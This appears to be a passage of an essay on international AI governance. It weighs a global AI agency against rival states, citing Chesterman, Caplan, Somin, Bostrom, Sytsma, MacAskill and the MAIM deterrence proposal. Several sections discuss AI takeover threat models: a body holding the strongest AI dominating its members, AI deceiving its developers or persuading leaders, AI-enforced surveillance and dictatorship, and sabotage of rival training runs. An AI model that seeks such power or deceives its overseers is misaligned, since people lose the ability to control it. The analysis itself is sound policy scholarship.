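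The UN has little money of its own. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that when UN members discussed AI at the Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no appetite for an ambitious new institution and little money to fund one. At the same summit, Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training, about 3% of the UN's annual regular budget. Paying for training is not sinister in itself, but a UN that relied on such gifts might find it awkward to investigate the donor.

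Hassabis's plan would make the dependence on industry money permanent, since AI companies would pay for the body that vetted their models. He bases the plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. Compulsory fees are safer than gifts because a company can't withhold them after an unfavourable decision. But the industry would still have influence over who sits on the board, and a foreign government would have no obvious way to object.

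Staffing also favors the powerful. By convention, the head of the IMF has always been a European and the head of the World Bank an American. An AI agency would also need staff who understand frontier systems, and most of these people work for the companies it would regulate. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. A global agency would therefore face the same conflicts of interest as Ball's private regulators.

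Even expert staff would need access to the models and enough compute to test them. In mid-2026, the Trump administration arranged to examine frontier models before their release over cybersecurity concerns. Chesterman points out that companies took part voluntarily and that the benchmarking process was classified. American officials could therefore learn about a dangerous capability unknown to officials in Nairobi or Brasília. A global agency could correct this imbalance if companies had to give it the same access, but if access were voluntary, it would probably learn only what the companies and Washington were willing to share.

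### Who are "we"?

Chesterman's 2026 essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in its 600 pages. He finds many reasons why "we" need global governance of AI, but little explanation of why the states and companies that hold power would create it.

States control markets, chips and the companies themselves, while companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman thinks the book badly underestimates this shift of power from public to private hands. He cites the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

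Chesterman does not claim that governments are powerless. American export controls have kept advanced chips from China, and in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce the extension. The United States therefore holds most of the power to restrain AI companies, and whether it uses that power depends on who wins its elections.

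A global AI body would depend on states for the power to enforce its rules. It could not enter a data centre in Texas unless American law required the owner to let it in. In practice, a call for humanity to limit frontier AI would be a call for Congress to pass a law and for later Congresses not to repeal it. This isn't a reason to give up on a global body, but its supporters would need to persuade Congress.

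Chesterman also thinks that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. If he is right, governments might create an AI agency in a hurry after a disaster, when poorer countries would have little chance to negotiate its terms.

### Choosing a patron

Schoemaker argues that the arrangements on offer give weak states a false choice. A poorer country lacks the leverage that Europe gets from its market and ASML, so it faces a choice between patrons. He thinks predictions about AI make this choice seem inevitable. If a few American and Chinese companies will always be far ahead, a small country has to attach itself to one side, but if cheaper open models stay good enough, it could build on those instead.

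Schoemaker would like such countries to combine their resources and bargain together. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 for this purpose. A continental market could get better terms from chip suppliers than some fifty governments negotiating separately. But Schoemaker admits that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund is so far mostly unfunded, and buying chips together does not give African countries control over who makes them.

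Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, is just as suspicious of existing institutions. In *A World Without Order and the Machine that Runs It* (2026), she calls the rules-based international order a facade that concealed decisions about power and exclusion. She also warns against treating "middle powers" such as Canada as representatives of the rest, because countries with real global influence have different interests from the poorest ones, whose people have usually suffered most from global politics.

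The Canadian government, for example, might accept strict limits on open models in return for guaranteed access to American ones. A government that could not afford the American models would be worse off under the same deal. Neither country is one of the two leading powers, but only Canada would be likely to take part in their negotiations.

### Do ordinary people trust global institutions?

The officials, academics and campaigners who would design a global AI body may trust such bodies more than most people do. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen tested this in *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) by comparing two sets of surveys from 2017 to 2019 in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. One set covered thousands of members of the public, and the other several hundred people in leading positions in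 politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society.

Both groups rated their confidence in six organisations: the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court. Elites had more confidence on average in all six. The gap appeared in four of the five countries and in every type of elite, including civil society leaders, who often claim to speak for the public.

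One possible explanation for the gap is that global institutions serve elites. The research found some support for this, since economic status helped to explain the gap. Political values and attachment to one's country or to the wider world also mattered, but trust in institutions at home mattered most. People who distrust their own government tend to distrust the UN as well, and elites are more likely to trust both.

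If people doubt global institutions because they doubt politics in general, many of them will also be unhappy to leave AI to their own government. This weakens the case for keeping control of AI with states. The surveys covered only five countries, and they predate ChatGPT and the pandemic. They also covered only organisations that already existed, so they do not show what people would think of an agency that could stop a dangerous training run.

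Advocates of a global body should still worry about the gap, because a body that relies on national courts and parliaments needs public support for unpopular decisions. A politician who wanted to defy it could call it a project of foreign elites, and the survey suggests that many voters would be receptive.

### Would weak states do better without a global body?

Critics of global institutions have shown that strong states tend to dominate them. But strong states also dominate a world of competing states, so weak states would not necessarily be better off in one.

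The January 2025 American rules on AI exports show how little say other countries can have. Besides the controls on model weights, the rules divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, about 120 countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on how many they could buy, and a third group could buy almost none. The US government chose the groups itself, and other countries had no vote on their placement and no court to appeal to. The Trump administration dropped the scheme before its main limits took effect, and other countries had no say in that decision either.

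In *A postcosmopolitan condition?* (2024), the political theorist Brian Milstein answers a similar criticism from the left, where many see global institutions as a way to protect markets from democracy and want to return power to states. Milstein agrees that bodies such as the IMF have restricted what elected governments can do, but argues that a world of closed, rival states can be just as exploitative. A government can make its own economic choices only if it can afford to lose foreign trade and investment, and many cannot. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, was already complaining of "neocolonial" control in the 1960s, when newly independent states were supposed to be sovereign.

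AI strengthens this reply, because sovereignty does not protect a state from the risks that a foreign laboratory takes. Adams adds that companies benefit from the lack of common rules. They can train models where data protection is weak, put data centres where electricity is cheap and send the most harmful work, such as viewing violent content, to countries where workers have few protections. She therefore wants global rules that leave room for local values, even though she regards the old order as a facade.

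International bodies have sometimes given weak states a voice they would not otherwise have had. Yamanaka notes that small states gained a louder voice in the Assembly of the League of Nations. In 1997, Costa Rica won a case at the World Trade Organization against American limits on its underwear exports, and the United States let the limits lapse. Costa Rica probably could not have achieved this by threatening to retaliate.

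Antigua and Barbuda, a country of about 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. Since 2019 the organisation has been unable to hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A small state's victory therefore seems to last only as long as a powerful state tolerates it, and the United States would tolerate much less in a dispute over superintelligence than in one over trade.

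Schoemaker makes a more modest case for the UN. He accepts that any of the five permanent members can stall the Security Council, but argues that the wider system belongs to no single power and that states can take part without first joining a bloc. This helps countries that want to work out a common position, but it gives them no control over frontier AI unless the states that have the technology agree to listen.

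Better voting rules could give weak states some power over decisions, as well as a chance to speak. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, tries to reach decisions by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs support from 60% of the members, and from members that together provide 60% of the money. Developing countries won this rule in the 1990s, after objecting to the World Bank's control of the fund.

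An AI body could require each proposal to win the support of 60% of states, and of states that together hold 60% of compute. The United States could block any proposal, but so could any 78 states. The 118 countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives in the UN count would have more than enough votes to stop a deal that ignored them. Rich and poor countries would have to bargain with each other, as they do at the Facility.

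If both sides had a veto, they might often fail to agree, and the effect of a deadlock would depend on whether training runs were allowed by default. If the body had to vote to stop each dangerous run, a deadlock would let the run go ahead, which would suit the states and companies already in the lead. A deadlock would stop the run if every large training run needed the body's approval in advance. Poorer countries might therefore gain more from a rule that required approval than from a larger share of the votes.

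## Could a global authority become a tyranny that no one can leave?

A body that had to approve every large training run might protect people from reckless laboratories, but it could also abuse its power, and nobody could move out of its reach. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant had a similar worry about world government. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that states without a common law live under a constant threat of war, and that in theory they ought to form a single state that would grow to include every nation. He expected them to refuse, so he proposed a federation of free states that would promise not to fight each other but would keep their own laws, with no higher authority to coerce them. He called this a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and admitted that war could always break out again.

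He also preferred separate states to a "universal monarchy", in which one power had absorbed all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The American philosopher John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. But Rawls also thought that international organisations could sanction states for violating human rights and, in grave cases, intervene with force. Someone can therefore accept his objection to world government and still want an AI agency that can punish states.

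Scholars disagree about why Kant thought a world state could become despotic. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads him as warning only against a world state created by force, not one that states joined voluntarily. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant knew most states had begun with violence and still expected them to improve, so the danger must lie in how a world state would work. People restrain their rulers through public argument, but they lose interest in politics that is remote from their lives. Rulers with foreign rivals also have to allow some freedom, because they need the wealth that commerce brings, whereas a world ruler would have no rivals. If Fang is right, even a voluntary world republic would be in danger of becoming despotic.

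### Three separate claims

People who fear a global tyranny usually combine three claims:

- a world authority would be more likely than a single state to become despotic;
- its despotism would be harder to end;
- the world would lose the benefit of rival states trying different policies.

Suppose a free government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 4% chance each year of ending. In the long run, such a country spends 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of its time under tyranny. In a world of many such countries, about a fifth are tyrannies at any moment. A world government with the same odds would also be a tyranny about a fifth of the time, so the average person would be no worse off.

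A single global government makes tyranny more common on average only if it changes the odds of tyranny starting or ending. If a global tyranny had a 1% chance of starting each year and, once established, a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the world would spend about 91% of its time under one. Halving the chance of it starting would reduce this only to 83%. Over long periods, then, it matters most whether people could end a global tyranny.

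### What has ended totalitarian regimes

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied how the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century ended. Totalitarian regimes try to change how people think and live, while ordinary dictatorships mostly want obedience. Caplan's main examples of totalitarian regimes are Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China.

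The Nazis lost power only when foreign armies defeated them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people to death. Their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up.

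Caplan thinks these regimes softened largely because their leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the comparison by cutting itself off, but it then learns less from abroad and may fall so far behind that others can easily overthrow it. A totalitarian world state would not have this problem, because it would have no foreign enemies or free neighbours and could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

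This explanation is plausible, but it relies on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. North Korea is also an awkward example for him, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice, despite having a rich and free neighbour. Foreign competition may be a less reliable cure for totalitarianism than he suggests.

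Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system of states does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it decayed, no free countries would be left as a safety valve.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses, but they give a rough idea of how much safety a world government would have to provide. If permanent totalitarianism is as bad as extinction, a world government would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it is half as bad, a cut of 12 or 13 points would be enough. Caplan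 suspects that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would die out without drastic action. But he thinks people tend to exaggerate such dangers, and he worries that they will unite the world to prevent a disaster that was never coming. Hughes (2008) made the opposite complaint in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, that people who study catastrophic risks worry about government and forget that anarchy has risks too. How to weigh these worries depends heavily on the danger from AI. Someone who sees a 50% chance that an AI race will end in extinction, and thinks a world government would remove most of that risk, should accept the risk of totalitarianism that Caplan describes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should refuse, unless they think totalitarianism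 would be far less bad than extinction.

### What AI would add

Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to make totalitarianism last, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify these sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

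AI could make surveillance useful against those sceptics. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers, any of whom might have been sceptics themselves. An AI system could read every official's messages, compare them with the official's public statements and flag anyone who seemed insincere. It would make mistakes, but a totalitarian government might not mind punishing some loyal officials.

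Rulers also depend on people who are willing to use force. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Armed robots would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse it. A dictator might even solve the problem of succession by leaving behind AI systems that kept enforcing his policies after his death. If AI did most of the work, he would no longer need the free commerce that Kant thought would restrain rulers.

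These tools would also help national dictators. They weaken one of Caplan's reasons for wanting many states, because a closed country could use AI for research and keep up with its rivals without exposing its leaders to foreign ideas. But foreign governments could still defeat the regime in a war or shelter people who escaped it. If AI makes tyrannies harder to end from within, outside help matters more, so on balance AI seems to strengthen the case against a single authority.

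### The freedom to leave

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, by the law professor Ilya Somin, opposes world government because people could not escape it by emigrating. Opponents of world government are often nationalists, but Somin calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world and supports free trade and largely open borders. He values the freedom to "vote with your feet" by moving to a better-governed country. Voters have little reason to learn about policy because a single vote almost never decides an election, whereas emigrants change which government they live under and so have good reason to choose carefully.

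Emigration can also help the people who stay. Governments that want to keep skilled workers have some reason to treat them well, and an open border can bring down a regime. Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in September 1989. Tens of thousands left, and the Berlin Wall fell two months later.

Somin also doubts that a democratic world government would stay democratic. He supposes that it has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that gives a 63% chance of dictatorship, not the 37% he states, which is the chance that democracy would survive. The correct figure strengthens his argument. To keep the risk below 10% over a century, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.1%.

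Cosmopolitans could reply that most people cannot leave even now. Only about 4% of the world's people live outside their country of birth, and rich countries turn away many who want to come. Somin concedes that a world government might remove these barriers and let people choose between regions with different policies. But he notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders, and he thinks states can admit more migrants without a world government. States can do this, but a farmer in Malawi who cannot get a visa gains little from the existence of other countries.

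The freedom to leave lets a dissident flee a surveillance state, but it also lets an AI company move abroad to avoid a safety rule, which can be dangerous. A global body could probably hold the company to the rule without trapping the dissident if it controlled only the largest training runs and left migration and most other policy to states. Somin's argument is therefore much weaker against such a body than against a world government, though he warns that powerful global institutions could effectively become a world state.

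He would rather rely on agreements between the major powers. With only a few parties, each knows that the agreement may collapse without its contribution. This suits AI in one respect, since the United States and China have most of the compute. But this approach assumes that each would notice if the other cheated, and that neither could win by cheating first.

### Many experiments or one

Governments can also learn from each other's mistakes. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, West Germany and dozens of other countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve it without better evidence. If a single world agency had approved it for every country, many more American children would have been born with these defects.

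But this works only if the best results spread further than the worst ones. Suppose ten states choose policies independently, and each has a 50% chance of choosing well. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and the others can copy it. Now suppose each has a 5% chance of making a mistake that kills everyone. The chance of disaster is 40% with ten states and 5% with a single authority. States can safely try different rules for AI in schools or hospitals, but not for controlling a superintelligence, because one state's failure could kill everyone.

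Several institutions could also do the same job in different ways. *Degenerate Cosmopolitanism*, an essay in the journal *Social Philosophy and Policy*, argues that cosmopolitans should prefer this arrangement to an international government. "Degenerate" is a technical term here for a system whose parts have overlapping functions, which makes it more robust. For example, two AI inspectorates with different staff and methods would be harder to deceive or bribe than one.

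*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on AI safety, makes a broader case for a multipolar world, in which several independent powers can check one another. It admits four disadvantages:

- many more people could get the means to launch devastating biological attacks or cyberattacks;
- someone might always be trying to take over;
- rivals could get stuck in races that none of them wants;
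- the United States might miss its chance to secure Enlightenment values before China caught up or sabotaged its projects.

The post sets seven dangers of central control against these. A single organisation could lock in its own values and gradually stagnate, and the struggle to lead it would favour ruthless people. One accident or theft could be catastrophic. Fewer outsiders would test the organisation's AI, which might make it easier for the AI to deceive the organisation. Rivals might attack before the organisation gained full control. Concentrated power has also often accompanied totalitarianism and even genocide.

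*Multipolar AI is Underrated* concludes only that multipolar plans deserve more attention, not that seven dangers outweigh four. The historical evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the worst regimes of the last century arose in a world of many states. The danger of attack would mostly disappear if every great power had joined the organisation. The point about deception is more persuasive, because a rival laboratory has the skill and motive to expose a dangerous fault, but more laboratories also mean more chances for somebody to build a deceptive system.

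Measures against one of these dangers can easily worsen another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, treats the choice between control and distribution as a particularly important example. The Foresight post expresses hope that AI could ease this conflict by helping people find and enforce agreements without a central authority. Two AI systems might read each other's code to check that both will keep a promise. That could work for businesses, but few governments would show a rival the code of their military systems.

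### Could divided powers prevent a tyranny?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks people can have a common authority without a common ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and that modern technology has made this necessary on a global scale. He wants a world government in which states restrain each other. One of his models is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states shared a government but it had no monopoly on legitimate force, because they kept their own militias.

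That example is only partly reassuring. The limits on the US federal government's power also protected slavery, and the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Somin adds that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. An AI disaster would be such a crisis. Still, he grants that federal limits have probably kept some governments less centralised than they would otherwise be.

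An AI body could build some of its limits into hardware. Suppose five countries each hold a digital key, and a large training run cannot start without four of them. If a would-be tyrant has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each country's key, his chance of getting at least four is about 0.05%. With a single key, it would be 10%. However, he could block every run with only two keys, and his chance of getting at least two is about 8%. This seems a good tradeoff, since blocking a useful run would usually do less harm than approving a dangerous one.

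In practice, the chances would not be independent. A government that controlled the supply of chips could pressure several key-holders at once, and any government might try to break the locks on chips in its own territory. Divided keys would make abuse harder, but the real risk would be well above 0.05%.

### Would an expiry date help?

A sunset clause would end the body's authority after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless its members voted to renew it. Members could then get rid of a bad institution by doing nothing. But temporary arrangements often last. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure and still has it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

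An expiry date could also tempt states to cheat, because they have less cooperation to lose when an agreement is about to end. In the earlier example of repeated choices, restraint was worth 3 a year, racing alone 4 and mutual racing 2. Suppose that a failure to renew would start a race. If a year's head start could not be decisive, a state in the final year should keep the agreement as long as it thought renewal was at least 11% likely. If the head start had a 20% chance of bringing permanent dominance, that threshold would rise to 51%. Expiry dates are therefore riskiest for technologies where a short lead could be decisive, which are also the ones that most need a global agreement.

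### Could a body for AI remain a body for AI?

Caplan doubts that a powerful agency could stick to one issue. He imagines a global environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals. Because environmental rules affect so much of the economy, the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and might grow into a political union. AI could affect even more of the economy, as well as policing and war.

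The historical evidence is mixed. The European Coal and Steel Community began in 1952 with authority over two industries, and its successor, the European Union, makes law on much of economic life. But every member had to ratify the treaties that expanded its powers, and Britain left in 2020. The Universal Postal Union, by contrast, has coordinated international mail since 1874 without trying to govern anything else.

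After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. This was in effect a new law for the whole world, and the Council made it without a new treaty by broadly interpreting its existing power over threats to peace. A body with authority over "dangerous AI" could expand its role in the same way. A rule about training runs above a certain amount of compute would leave less room for interpretation, but the body would have to keep lowering the limit as training came to need less compute.

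Most international bodies stay within their mandates partly because they are weak. They depend on member states for money and soldiers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear facilities but has no nuclear weapons of its own.

A body that held the strongest AI would be much harder to restrain. It could earn its own money, find weaknesses in its members' computer networks and plan better than any government that opposed it. If it could also stop everyone else from building a comparable system, its members might never catch up. A state could still have a legal right to withdraw, but it would lose access to the best AI, and the body could still use that AI against it. An expiry date on the body's authority would work only if the people who controlled the AI agreed to give it up, or if the AI could enforce the date against them.

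The risk of tyranny is a strong reason to keep inspection separate from ownership. Inspectors could test models on the developers' own computers without taking copies. They would need experts and some compute, but not the most capable system in the world. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI would be far more dangerous, even if its charter limited it to research.

However, an inspectorate might be too weak to stop a state that had already built a superintelligence in secret. Inspectors would have to discover the project early enough for other states to cut off its chip supply or take stronger action. If early detection proved impossible, supporters of a global body would have to choose between a body too weak to prevent a single state from dominating the world and one powerful enough to dominate the world itself.

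## Without a global body, would power stay divided among states?

A world that rejected a global body for AI could still end up under a single power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist.

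A singleton could leave most decisions to its members, as a liberal democracy does, but it would always be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually. States might create it by agreement, or a project with a large enough lead in AI might stop everyone else from catching up. He suggests that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one formed through one side's victory.

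The case for leaving AI to competing states therefore relies on the prediction that either no one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, or the states facing domination will prevent it.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Kokotajlo (2019) summarises, and argues against, a common reason for expecting power to stay divided. The argument is that AI will spread as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, when growth was continuous and many countries shared in it by trading and by stealing each other's technology. On this view, one project is very unlikely to innovate more than the rest of the world combined, and if it pulls slightly ahead, the others can form a coalition against it.

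AI might break this pattern by taking over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". It describes a hypothetical laboratory running 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the laboratory would make a decade's progress in a year.

Suppose that an American laboratory automates its research six months before a Chinese one, and that its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the Chinese laboratory automates its own research, the American one will be about five years ahead, measured at the old pace. To gain this lead, the American laboratory only needs to automate first, even if it wasn't out-innovating the rest of the world beforehand.

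A state with a technological lead still has to turn it into a military one. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the first, a state might be able to cripple its rivals' power grids or defeat their conventional forces, but still fear their nuclear weapons. At the second, it might overcome those weapons too, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher, or with a working missile defence. Only the second would be a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to disarm North Korea.

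Whether a lead would grow or fade is partly a question of economics. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models it for the American research organisation RAND. In the simplest version, the leader is ahead of the follower in two ways: it has better AI, and it uses AI more widely. If nothing else happened, these gaps would shrink at rates a and b as the follower caught up. But better AI is worth using more widely (an effect of strength ρ), and wider use provides experience that improves the AI (an effect of strength β). The lead grows if

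βρ > ab

If each gap would close at 20% a year by itself, ab is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ab, so the lead fades. When both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than ab, so the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. The gaps can grow this way even if the AI does no research on itself.

The full model adds chips and capital, and Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of it with widely varying assumptions. The two economies converged in 20–24% of the simulations. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39–62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could respond. In about 96% of these cases, AI sped up its own improvement.

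Sytsma chose wide ranges for quantities that nobody can yet measure, so these percentages are not forecasts. He also assumed that AI could fully replace human workers and would stay under control. The more useful result is that a longer head start made the divergence more extreme but hardly changed whether it happened. A lead of only a few months is therefore not reassuring by itself, because it may be enough to produce divergence if the feedback is strong. If the feedback is weak, even a two-year lead may not be enough.

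### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill, explores what would follow from a very fast rise in capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Assuming that its developers can control it, the argument goes as follows:

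1. The first project to build AGI decides what rules the AI follows, and its governing board would probably keep the final say.
2. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop them from building superintelligence.
3. The project would then decide what happened to everyone else. It could give power away, but only if it chose to.
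4. So it would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

MacAskill doesn't say this is the most likely outcome, and he holds his conclusions weakly. He thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A single government's project would be harder to restrain, but other states could threaten war or cut off supplies for making chips until they got access to the AI. A group of governments that included the main chip-making countries would be the hardest to restrain.

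He nevertheless recommends a group of governments, because he thinks it is less likely to become a dictatorship. He supposes that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to agree, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

That calculation treats the leaders as independent. The same economic crisis or political movement could affect several democracies at once, and the AI might persuade their leaders. If there is even a 2% chance that a common cause would turn all four, the risk is more than ten times MacAskill's figure. That is much lower than 20%, so his conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin.

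### Who would have the votes?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. They would hold shares as follows:

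| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that invest | 23% |

Votes would depend on shares, but companies and individuals would get no votes. The United States would therefore have enough votes to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which rules the AI must follow and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, so the four from the chip supply chain could do so together.

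The two-thirds vote requirement might restrain the United States less than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It would then need no other country's votes, and only the founders' separate right to block a decision would restrain it.

MacAskill wants to fix each country's share of the votes because AGI could make rapid population growth possible. If votes depended on population, a country might gain power by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. He rejects one vote per country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

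Written rules would not stop an American president from seizing the project. Half the computers would be in the United States, so MacAskill proposes giving every founder's leadership access to a kill switch. The project would also encrypt the finished models and divide them between the founders, so nobody could use one unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards matter more than the exact voting shares, and nobody knows whether they would work against a state that physically controlled the buildings.

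### What Intelsat shows

Members would have to replace these temporary terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045, whichever came first. The precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites.

The United States had the technology to build a global satellite communications system alone. But it wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, and it needed ground stations abroad. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain the United States struck with its allies in 1964. The interim agreement gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, which meant winning some European support. On certain matters, this extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so that Europe could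 not block them forever.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. Its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and began to move management away from the American company that had run the system.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a valuable technology and later accept less control over it. But the United States was sharing a telephone and television network, while armed forces had their own satellites, and it still needed its partners in 1973. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone and could refuse to renegotiate. Interim terms would therefore work best if AI progress was slow enough for the other members to keep some leverage, but MacAskill is worried about a different situation.

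### Is there a good reason to leave out most states?

MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. Other countries could buy shares, and he would encourage China to join. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get access to AI, part of the profits and a promise, which they could not enforce, that the project would not violate their sovereignty.

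His main reason is that the United States would not accept a global democracy in which it had about 4% of the votes. This is convincing, and pushing for such a democracy could make the United States more likely to go ahead alone.

He also argues that including everyone would add only a little moral diversity, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one more. But by this measure, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten would be as big an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to all 8 billion. Moral diversity depends more on how people differ than on how many there are, and nine rich allies probably disagree less than nine countries chosen at random would.

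The most controversial reason is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. MacAskill cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did.

The survey appears to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which gives a very different impression. The median across the 24 countries was 31%, the same as MacAskill's figure for likely members. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. A figure of 64% would fit an average weighted by population, with India counting for about two-fifths. Without India, that average would fall to about 50%.

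Two of the proposed founders are slightly above the median, with The Independent reporting 32% for the United States and 37% for Britain. The survey therefore gives some reason to worry about a system of one person, one vote, which MacAskill rejects anyway, but no reason to trust Britain rather than Sweden with a founder's veto.

The survey also left out China and Russia, the states whose exclusion from a global body would matter most. People who liked strong leaders did not necessarily reject democracy. Pew Research Center found that majorities in every country surveyed supported government by elected representatives, with a median of 77%. A better argument for excluding some states would rest on how their governments behave, since governments would cast the votes.

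### Could rivals stop each other by sabotage?

MacAskill wants to decide who wins the race to powerful AI, but AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the great powers can already prevent anyone from winning it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

A state would act against a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI, and above all against an intelligence recursion. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it could dominate the others. In either case the others have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the prospect of being stopped should discourage anyone from starting. The response could escalate in steps:

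1. Spies enter a developer's communications, devices and buildings.
2. Agents or hackers secretly steal models, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
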